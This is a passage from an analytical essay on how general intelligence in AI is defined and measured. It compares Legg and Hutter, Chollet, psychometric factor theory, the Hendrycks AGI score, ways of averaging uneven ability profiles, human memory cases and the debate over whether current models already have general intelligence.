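None of the three abilities appears in the formula, but each can raise V. Suppose an environment rewards the agent for pressing a left and a right button alternately and shows it nothing else. An agent that cannot remember its last press can do no better than press at random, which earns half the rewards. An agent that remembers but slips once in a hundred presses loses about one reward in a hundred. One that stops responding after half an hour loses all the later rewards. Memory, attention and reliability are therefore means to reward, and more memory than an environment requires gains the agent nothing there.

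*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) objects that no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. It cites the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. But the theorem weights all problems equally, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, so some agents can score much higher than others. A more practical difficulty is that no program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score.

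### Learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, argued in 2019 that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. If one leaves out the averaging over tasks and training histories, his formula has roughly this form:

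intelligence ≈ skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty increases as the test differs more from anything the system has practised. If one player needs ten rounds to reach a certain level at an unfamiliar card game and another needs ten thousand to reach the same level, the first has shown more intelligence.

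By this definition, a large store of knowledge can make a system look more intelligent than it is. A program with a stored answer for every chess position would play perfectly, but all its skill would come from its priors. Chollet similarly complained that existing AI tests measure knowledge more than reasoning, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

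A learner still needs to remember what it has just tried. ARC Prize (2026) describes its ARC-AGI-3 test as a set of game-like environments that agents cannot memorise in advance, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 under the standard procedure, which removes the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent when it could keep that reasoning, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains. The higher score came from software built around OpenAI's own features, so retained reasoning may not account for the whole gap. But a gap of 37 points suggests that memory is important for learning quickly. Endurance and exact repetition matter much less here, because repeating a skill perfectly after learning it does not change how efficiently the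 system learned it.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, go further and propose dropping generality as a goal. Their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by the speed of learning. They argue that people are not general either, since even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, plays far worse than ordinary computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that the human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

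A machine with more memory and steadier attention could therefore learn some tasks that no person could. But the proposed measure covers only how fast a system learns, so a system that learned a task in an hour and forgot it overnight would score as well as one that learned it equally fast and remembered it for years. Reliability matters only indirectly, because a system has to make very few errors to outperform a good payroll clerk. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, so nobody can say which tasks outside the human range a system must be able to learn.

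### Performing many tasks, or most paid work

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a scale called Levels of AGI, which rates performance and breadth separately. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level applies to both narrow systems and general ones, which must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

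The chess program Stockfish is in the superhuman narrow category, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was only "Emerging", the lowest level of general AI. Calculator software is at level 0, for systems that are not AI, so exact repetition does not qualify conventional software as even narrow AI. Memory and reliability raise a system's level on this scale only by improving its performance on other tasks, and even perfect performance on one task doesn't move a system from the narrow column to the general one.

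OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Endurance and exactness help a machine meet this definition more than they help it meet others, because employers pay for a great deal of work in which both are valuable. Autonomy also requires an agent to keep track of a goal over many steps without supervision. However, the charter doesn't specify how to compare a person with a machine that does slightly worse work but does it all night.

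The set of tasks also changes as machines improve. Companies once employed many people to do arithmetic by hand, but machines now do it so cheaply that hardly anyone counts it as human work. If "economically valuable work" means the work people are still paid to do, each task that conventional software takes over is removed from the comparison.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has had its own account of general intelligence for much longer. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate about AGI has made little reference to it. Most major intelligence tests now follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

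The theory rests on factor analysis. Researchers give many people many different tests and calculate how strongly each pair of scores correlates. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, but some tests correlate especially strongly with each other, such as those that involve remembering lists. Researchers explain each such group by an underlying ability, or factor. These abilities also correlate with one another, which they explain by a single general factor, g.

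A test's g-loading is its correlation with the general factor. Reasoning tests usually have high loadings, and processing speed tests have lower ones. If a reasoning test has a loading of 0.8, a speed test has a loading of 0.5, and only the general factor connects them, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The complete theory has three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and narrow ones, such as remembering associations between pairs of items, at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a list by Kevin McGrew with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Short-term memory and long-term storage and retrieval are among the 16, so memory is part of intelligence in this theory. Sustained attention and exact repetition are not on the list of broad abilities. Psychometricians generally treat random slips as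 measurement error and use many questions so that the slips average out.

Factor analysis shows how people differ, so it shows little about abilities that nearly everyone has. Almost every adult who takes these tests can remember yesterday's conversation, so the correlations cannot show what a mind would be like without that ability. A language model whose weights stay fixed lacks it. Human correlations also don't have to hold for machines. A person with an exceptional memory for lists probably reasons better than average, but a database can have perfect recall without being able to reason.

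### A score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to build a test for machines. Its 33 authors include McGrew and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. Ten abilities are worth up to 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

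| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory, and GPT-5 earned only 8 of the 30 points for them. In working memory it got full marks for text and none for sound. In retrieval it got 4 of 6 points for producing ideas fluently from existing knowledge, but none of the 4 for avoiding false recall. Both models scored zero on all the storage tests, which cover everyday tasks such as recalling what was discussed with someone yesterday or following a new format that a colleague explained earlier in the week.

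A system gets full marks for matching the human standard and nothing extra for exceeding it, so a database holding every book ever printed would score no higher on recall than a person who can repeat an address after a delay. Exact recall of stored material is worth at most 3 points, and accurate arithmetic at most 2.

Sustained attention is not among the ten abilities or their components, although Hendrycks and colleagues describe on-the-spot reasoning as involving flexible control of attention. Reliable repetition is also missing, so two systems could have the same profile even if one made far more slips over a long working day.

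In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published profiles are well behind the current models. Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, gave a 50 per cent chance that some model would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI Arrives in 2028"). The team thought long-term storage was the only gap that would require a research breakthrough.

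### Whether workarounds count

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide a model's missing ability by substituting a stronger one, which they call a capability contortion. For example, a programmer who wants a model to work on a company's software may put all of it in the context window, because the model cannot learn it on the job. This is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and in their view fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated material.

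They make a similar argument about search. Looking up facts compensates for the model's inability to reliably recall what its weights contain, and makes it easier to overlook that the model has no lasting, updatable memory of its own experiences.

The interference Wang and Sun measured in long contexts supports the first complaint. But well-educated adults also keep diaries and look things up, and nobody takes this as proof that they cannot remember. If an assistant writes a client's preferences in a file and follows them a month later without a reminder, the client gets what a good memory would have provided. The difference between notes and memory matters when the job requires something nobody wrote down, or a skill that comes only with practice.

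Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes a direct test of long-term storage. Evaluators would teach a system something, end the session, wait, and test it again without the earlier text or other outside support. He also imagines a model whose reasoning score falls from 70 to 30 per cent overnight. That example fits language models badly, because their weights do not change between sessions. A model would lose what it learned during the session but reason as well the next day as before. The test is therefore useful for detecting missing long-term storage but is unlikely to expose weak reasoning.

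### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also divide general intelligence into ten abilities, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

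This scheme explicitly includes sustained attention in general intelligence, as one component of attention. The others include ignoring distractions, shifting focus and noticing unexpected changes. An agent that checks prices reliably all week but fails to notice that the supplier has changed currency would do well on sustained attention and badly on noticing changes. Memory includes forgetting, which means removing outdated, wrong or irrelevant information. It also includes prospective memory, the ability to carry out a planned action at the right moment, such as buying milk on reaching the shop.

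Burnell and colleagues score what a system accomplishes and deliberately ignore how it does so. A system that keeps good notes in a file could therefore get credit for memory. They treat variation between repeated runs as a source of uncertainty about a system's score, so they don't treat reliability as a faculty either. Two systems could each succeed on 90 per cent of attempts, with one always failing the same tenth of the tasks and the other failing at random. A user could learn to avoid the first system's failures, but not the random ones.

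Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median of their adult sample on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. Most adults would fall short of this standard on at least one faculty. If the ten scores were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If the scores were normally distributed and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, one person in eleven would be.

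The framework's published profiles all describe hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests did not exist in March 2026. Google DeepMind announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps, which according to Burnell and colleagues include attention and learning. Nobody appears to have published a profile of a 2026 model under this framework or that of Hendrycks and colleagues, so it is unknown how the strongest current models would compare with people on sustained attention as this framework defines it.

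### Combining uneven abilities into one number

GPT-5's total of 57 is the arithmetic mean of its ten scores, expressed as a percentage. With this method, full marks in mathematics can offset a complete lack of long-term storage. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability. He proposes the generalised mean, in which a number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

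M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Lower values of p give the weakest abilities still more influence. Since one of GPT-5's scores is zero, its geometric mean is also zero. The table shows how the result would change if GPT-5 earned a single point for long-term storage.

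| Method | GPT-5 as published | With 1 point for storage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 57% | 58% |
| Generalised mean with p = 0.5 | 49% | 54% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 49% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 37% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 10% |

Fourati calculates the mean for every value of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results over that range, which gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5. He uses a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the published 57. One more point for storage would roughly double GPT-5's result on his measure but hardly change the arithmetic mean.

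This sensitivity is a serious weakness, because the difference between 0 and 1 may depend on a few test questions or on how the examiner rounds. Fourati also replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, since any zero would make the geometric mean zero, and reports a mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5. A number a thousand times smaller would give 8 per cent. The correct value is zero, so he gets 16 per cent only because of the number he chose.

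Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that its results are close to the models' scores on difficult reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5, for example, scored 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the 24 per cent his measure gives GPT-5 than to 57 per cent. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles.

The case of Henry Molaison also counts against treating one missing ability as decisive. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting new memories of facts and events. Two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, above the average of 100. With a zero for memory storage, the geometric mean of his profile would put his general intelligence at zero. The arithmetic mean would lower his total by at most 10 points, which hardly reflects that he needed care for the rest of his life.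 Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a high total could hide this kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

### Equal weights and tests designed for people

Reynolds rejects the equal weights for a related reason. He argues that storage and speed should not count equally, because a slow system can still learn over time, whereas a system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. He suggests basing the weights mainly on g-loadings from human studies, and partly on which abilities others depend on. His example gives 14 per cent to reasoning, 13 each to knowledge and mathematics, 12 each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8 each to vision and hearing, 7 each to storage and retrieval, and 6 to speed.

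With these weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to about 64 per cent, because storage counts for less than the 10 per cent it had under equal weights and the model's best abilities count for more. The result counts against Reynolds's own argument. Human g-loadings show how well one ability predicts the others among people who have all of them, but not what a system could do without one. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point and wants to revise them after experiments that weaken or strengthen one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the rest. Such experiments would be better evidence than human correlations.

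Another objection is that the tests themselves are designed around people, and different weights would not answer it. A blind person would lose up to 10 points for vision in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, though few people would call her less generally intelligent. They acknowledge that their examples are in English and assume familiarity with particular cultures. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a human standard also ignores useful tasks that no person can do. Burnell and colleagues agree that some human abilities may not matter for machines, and that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

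The tests may also measure something different in a machine. Repeating a list of digits is a useful test for people because those who do it well tend to be good at other things that require working memory, but a short program can repeat a million digits and do nothing else. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using several different tasks for each ability, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, including some that require the system to use what it remembers.

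## Whether superhuman performance on narrow tasks is evidence of general intelligence

If a new colleague could repeat a fifty-digit number after hearing it once, most people would expect her to be good at other mental work too. Many people extend the same expectation to machines:

1. People who do well on tests of memory and attention tend to do well on other mental tests.
2. Machines far exceed people on tests of memory and attention.
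3. Therefore machines are generally intelligent.

The first premise is true. The second is true of databases and fixed detectors, but only partly true of language models. Even if both premises were true without exception, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the argument also assumes that memory and other abilities go together in machines as they do in people.

### The correlation in people

Psychologists have most closely studied the link between working memory and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews this research. An analysis of 86 samples found an average correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Analyses that reduced noise by combining several tests of each ability found correlations of 0.72 and 0.85. An influential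 early study reported correlations between 0.80 and 0.90, but it used arithmetic problems to measure both abilities, so people good at arithmetic had an advantage on both measures.

Plain storage, where machines have their largest advantage, is a weaker guide to reasoning than working memory. Repeating digits backwards is almost twice as strongly related to intelligence as repeating them in the original order, apparently because reversing the digits takes mental work as well as storage. In one study, short-term memory tests that required little or no such work predicted nothing about reasoning beyond what working memory tests did.

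Training people's working memory doesn't seem to raise their intelligence either. Hagemann and colleagues cite an analysis of 87 training studies in which people improved a great deal on the tasks they had practised, a little on other memory tasks, and hardly at all on tests related to intelligence. In their own experiment, 60 people solved visual reasoning puzzles while doing a second task that occupied part of their working memory. Occupying the part that controls attention lowered the puzzle scores, but it explained only 15 per cent of the variation in them, compared with 40 per cent for scores on memory tasks. Working memory therefore seems to contribute to reasoning, but other abilities must too.

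These figures all describe differences among people, whose abilities share many influences, such as health, schooling and motivation. Similarly, people with long arms tend to have long legs because the same genes and nutrition affect both. A machine can have one ability without the others, just as a crane has a long arm without having legs.

The human correlation between memory and reasoning can be badly misleading when applied to machines. Suppose people remember seven digits on average, with a standard deviation of one. At a correlation of 0.48, the best guess for someone who remembers nine digits is a reasoning score about one standard deviation above average. For a program that stores a million digits, the same formula predicts a score about 480,000 standard deviations above average, even though the program may have no reasoning ability at all.

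### People whose abilities come apart

The correlation is only a tendency even among people. In 1978 William Chase and Anders Ericsson began training a student named Steve Faloon, whom they called S.F., to remember digits. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson recalls him as about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find. According to Chase and Ericsson's *Skill and Working Memory* (1982), a researcher read digits aloud at one per second, and S.F. repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he succeeded and one shorter if he failed. His span rose from an ordinary 7 digits to 82 over two years and 264 sessions.

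S.F., a keen runner, learned to hear groups of digits as running times. He heard 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile at the time. He also learned a fixed structure for keeping the groups in order. When the researchers switched to letters after three months, his span fell back to about six. A second student who learned the same system reached 68 digits. The technique made digit span a poor measure of S.F.'s general memory, although it had been a reasonable one before he started practising.

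Chess masters' memory is similarly limited. They can recall almost a whole board after looking at it for five to ten seconds, while novices recall three or four pieces. But when researchers place the pieces at random, masters and novices both do poorly. The masters' advantage comes from knowing patterns that occur in real games.

Savants combine an extraordinary skill with serious difficulties elsewhere. Some can name the day of the week for any date across several centuries. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, reportedly knew thousands of books by heart but needed help with everyday tasks such as dressing. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) notes that many autistic people object to the savant label, partly because it encourages a stereotype, and that many savants are not autistic. Such cases are too rare to refute the correlation between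 cognitive abilities, but they show that even a human brain can have an exceptional memory without the abilities that usually accompany it.

Henry Molaison (H.M.) had the opposite combination. After brain surgery he could not form lasting new memories of facts and events, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test. His case counts against the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that a system without long-term storage cannot have full general intelligence, since he could reason without storing new memories of this kind and perhaps a machine could too.

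One reply is that Molaison was 27 at the time of the operation and had already learned to speak, read and reason while his long-term memory still worked. He also kept some ability to form long-term memories. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he got better over three days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. Another reply is that an intelligence test takes an hour or two, so it doesn't measure whether someone can learn a new job over several weeks. Molaison could not do that if the job depended on remembering new facts.

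His case therefore shows that a mind can reason well within a conversation without storing new facts. It doesn't show that his mind could have developed without storage, or that it could manage every kind of task. A language model with fixed weights is in a somewhat similar position. Whether this disqualifies it from being generally intelligent depends on whether general intelligence includes learning over days and weeks.

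### A common factor in language models

If abilities correlated in machines as they do in people, that would support the assumption the argument depends on. Researchers can check by giving many language models the same tests and analysing the scores as psychologists analyse people's. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute did this with 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with complete results on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for people.

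Larger samples give lower but still substantial figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. In Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, the general factor explained about 66 per cent. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which the average correlation between tests was only 0.56 and the researchers needed more than one factor to explain the results.

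The common factor may reflect progress over time, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Similarly, in a group of children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size because both increase with age. Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time and found that the factor still explained 77 per cent of the variation, so progress accounts for only part of the factor. It may also arise because models learn from overlapping text and developers tune them to do well on the same well-known tests. The tests may measure much the same thing, which *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats as a weakness of current testing.

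Ilić and Gignac prefer to call the factor achievement rather than intelligence, because the tests mostly measure knowledge and practised skills and give little evidence of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The factor may also be getting weaker, though the evidence includes only four recent models, too few to establish a trend. It explained 92 per cent of the variation on four tests among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among the four released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear.

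Even in people, a common factor in test scores doesn't have to come from a single underlying capacity. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlap in the abilities tests draw on could also produce a common factor. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated abilities of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 250 / 500 = 0.5, even though there is no general ability.

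These studies support the modest prediction that a language model unusually good at mathematics will probably also be good at programming. They don't support the original argument, because the five tests in Krakauer's main analysis don't measure storage, sustained attention or exact repetition, and no database or payroll program could take them.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the American philosopher Ned Block showed how far memory could in principle replace intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length, all written by its programmers. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly what the two sides have typed so far, and prints the next line. It could pass a Turing test of that length, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. Yet Block argued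 that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because its programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the answers.

Nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 choices for each word, so the number of possible 20-word exchanges is:

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

This is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are nonsense, and the programmers could leave them out. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English contains about one bit of information per letter. That estimate implies about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, plausible strings of twenty five-letter words. All the computers in the world could not store even these, and doubling the length of the exchange would square the number.

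Block's machine, which looks up every answer in a table, shows that a machine could in principle give good answers without being intelligent. But the table would be too large for any real machine to store, so good answers are still useful evidence about real machines. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the rate Morris and colleagues measured in small models, a model with a trillion parameters would hold about 450 gigabytes. If it responds sensibly to a huge variety of questions that nobody foresaw, it must be computing its answers from much less stored material than the table would contain, though this doesn't show how general the computation is.

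The philosopher Tim Maudlin considers the size of the table irrelevant. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he writes that language models show that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Lookup works when people can list the possible questions in advance. Chess programmers have computed the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces, more than 400 trillion positions. A program with these tables plays such endings perfectly, but the tables don't cover positions with eight pieces. Similarly, if a published exam's questions and answers were in a model's training text, a high score may show only that the model has stored them.

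### Mistakes on easy tasks

Sceptics often make the reverse inference, that a machine which fails at an easy task cannot be generally intelligent. For example, a model that writes a good legal summary may miscount the people in a photograph, a mistake few adults would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject both this inference and the one from narrow superiority to general intelligence, because they think both assume that a single scale can rank all minds by intelligence.

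Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they see no neutral way to decide how much weight to give each possible goal and environment. One reasonable formula might give a system a score of 3.56 and another might give it a very different score. In the previous section, for example, the same ten scores for GPT-5 averaged either 57 per cent or zero, depending on the type of average used.

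Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have what they call strange intelligence, which combines superhuman strengths with failures that look absurd to people. Image classifiers, for example, can mislabel slightly altered pictures. Research by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that the classifiers are responding consistently to real patterns that people cannot see. People also make systematic mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

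A single striking mistake also shows little about how often a system fails. Suppose a million people each ask a model ten easy questions, and it gets one in 10,000 wrong. It would make 1,000 mistakes, enough for a new screenshot every day for more than two years. A much worse model would produce equally embarrassing screenshots, so a reader needs the failure rate to tell the two apart.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that such errors prove nothing "on their own". A model that miscounts objects in most photographs, however someone words the question, is less general by their own definition because it can do a narrower range of tasks. Their case against ranking also has limits. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, people can call it more capable without deciding how much each task should count. A single number also loses less information when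 abilities correlate more strongly. The common factor in language models suggests that one number summarises their scores on current tests fairly well, even if it would poorly summarise everything a mind could do.

### The claim that models already have general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that current language models have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They don't base the claim on memory or endurance, and in a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they deny general intelligence to a pocket calculator "despite superhuman ability at calculations".

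Chen and colleagues set out three levels of evidence for general intelligence, according to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two levels. They consider it unfair to ask more of machines, since people readily credit one another with general intelligence on weaker evidence. They also deny that general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of every subject or a human way of thinking.

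Some who argue that models have general intelligence answer objections with comparisons. Models state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories and are still intelligent. Models usually act only when given a task, but an oracle that only answered questions, always correctly, would still be intelligent. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in one. The last answer works if intelligence means skill. If it means efficiency in learning, as Chollet proposes, the faster learner is more intelligent.

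Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, that high test scores don't establish flexible competence. Developers often train models on tests or on very similar material, and the models can then do much worse in slightly different conditions. They also cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. This overconfidence is a practical weakness, but it doesn't show that models lack general intelligence, since it is common in people too. Their economic evidence, such as a forecast of small productivity gains, is indirect because companies can be slow to adopt even very capable systems.

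Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that models are not black boxes in the way people are, because engineers know that models work by statistically predicting tokens. He thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. But by this standard, people would seem to stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain, since a mechanism can explain how a system is intelligent rather than show that it is not.

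Maudlin makes a more moderate version of the point in the discussion at Daily Nous. Shoppers can tell at a glance that an apple is real, but they should look more closely if they know that some of the fruit on sale is fake. Similarly, humanlike answers from a system trained on human writing are weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answers from a person. This seems right, and it is a reason to ask for more varied evidence, but it doesn't show that no amount of evidence would be enough.

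Other replies concern philosophical assumptions and wording. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that a mental state depends on what it does, not what it is made of. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the *Nature* comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms were interchangeable. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that the comment defines general intelligence by what people can do, but dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards people.

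Chen and colleagues make a good case that current models have much greater breadth than a chess program or a calculator. Whether that breadth is enough for general intelligence depends on the definition. The word "almost" in their initial, informal definition leaves room for a good deal of disagreement, and learning over weeks is a large part of what people do.

### Whether critics keep redefining intelligence

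Defenders of machine intelligence often complain that critics change the definition of intelligence after every success. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites chess, which many people regarded as a test of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It also notes that GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025 and attracted little attention. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has suggested that people downgrade each ability a machine acquires to keep "real" intelligence for themselves.

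Some changes to what counts as evidence of general intelligence were reasonable. Skill at chess seemed to be a sign of intelligence because people who play well can usually also plan, learn and reason about other things. Deep Blue could do none of this outside chess, so its victory showed that a machine can play well without those wider abilities. People who then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence were correcting the mistaken assumption that abilities which go together in people must also go together in machines. The argument that a machine's superior memory shows general intelligence depends on the same assumption.

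The Turing test has also proved less informative than it once seemed. According to Johnson, judges choosing between GPT-4.5 and a real person took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. Something the model did more convincingly than people, perhaps writing in a casual style, must have influenced them.

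The complaint that critics keep changing the tests for general intelligence is fair when they drop a test only because a machine has passed it, without explaining how it could have passed without the ability in question. Critics can avoid this complaint by stating in advance what would change their minds. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence dates from 2007 and Chollet's from 2019, so neither is a reaction to ChatGPT.

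Each side accuses the other of changing the definition of AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that proponents weakened the original idea by equating it with test scores or economically useful work. The consultancy Forrester complains in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that the industry keeps extending the definition, and says that GPT-6 Astra meets a definition Forrester published 13 months earlier. The definition can also have commercial consequences. Some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, so the two companies agreed in October 2025 that an independent expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have done so.

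### Evidence that would support generality

Tasks in which stored answers and narrow techniques help little would provide better evidence. One such test is transfer, which means using existing abilities on a new kind of task. S.F. failed it when the researchers replaced digits with letters. Evaluators could write tasks after a model's training has ended, keep them secret, and draw them from many unrelated fields. An agent that does bookkeeping well might have to plan a clinic's staff rota, find a fault in a diagram of a pump, and settle a dispute under the rules of an invented sport. Its bookkeeping would be part of a much wider competence if it did about as well as capable adults who were also new to these tasks, but the skill would be narrow if it did well only at bookkeeping, however few errors it made.

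Evaluators could also measure how many examples a system needs before it can do something new. Invented rules are useful for this because no system can have learned them beforehand. A tester could, for instance, make up a tax code, show the system three worked cases and ask it to handle a fourth that combines them in an unfamiliar way. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are therefore much better evidence of generality than any memory record would be. But games are only one kind of task, and Forrester notes that what is learned in this test is lost when the run ends. The delayed test that Reynolds proposes would show whether a system had kept what it learned.

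Recovery from unexpected failure is a third kind of evidence. An evaluator could give an agent a long job and change something halfway through without telling it, for instance by listing a supplier's prices per box instead of per item. The agent would have to notice that the prices no longer made sense, find the cause, correct the entries it had already made and go back to the original job. A good clerk would ring the supplier, while a conventional program would usually stop or carry on with the wrong prices. The evaluator would need many different faults, because developers can train an agent to handle those they know about.

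## What exact and tireless machines change about work

Payroll was one of the first office jobs that companies gave to computers. The choice fits the rule that each task should go to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. Engineers drew this rule from Fitts's list of the strengths of each. Under the rule, the computer works out the pay, and a clerk talks to the employee who thinks her overtime is wrong.

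### Dividing the tasks or changing the work

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the rule of giving each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. The first half of their title abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that automation forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer cannot hand one task to a machine and expect the rest of the job to stay the same.

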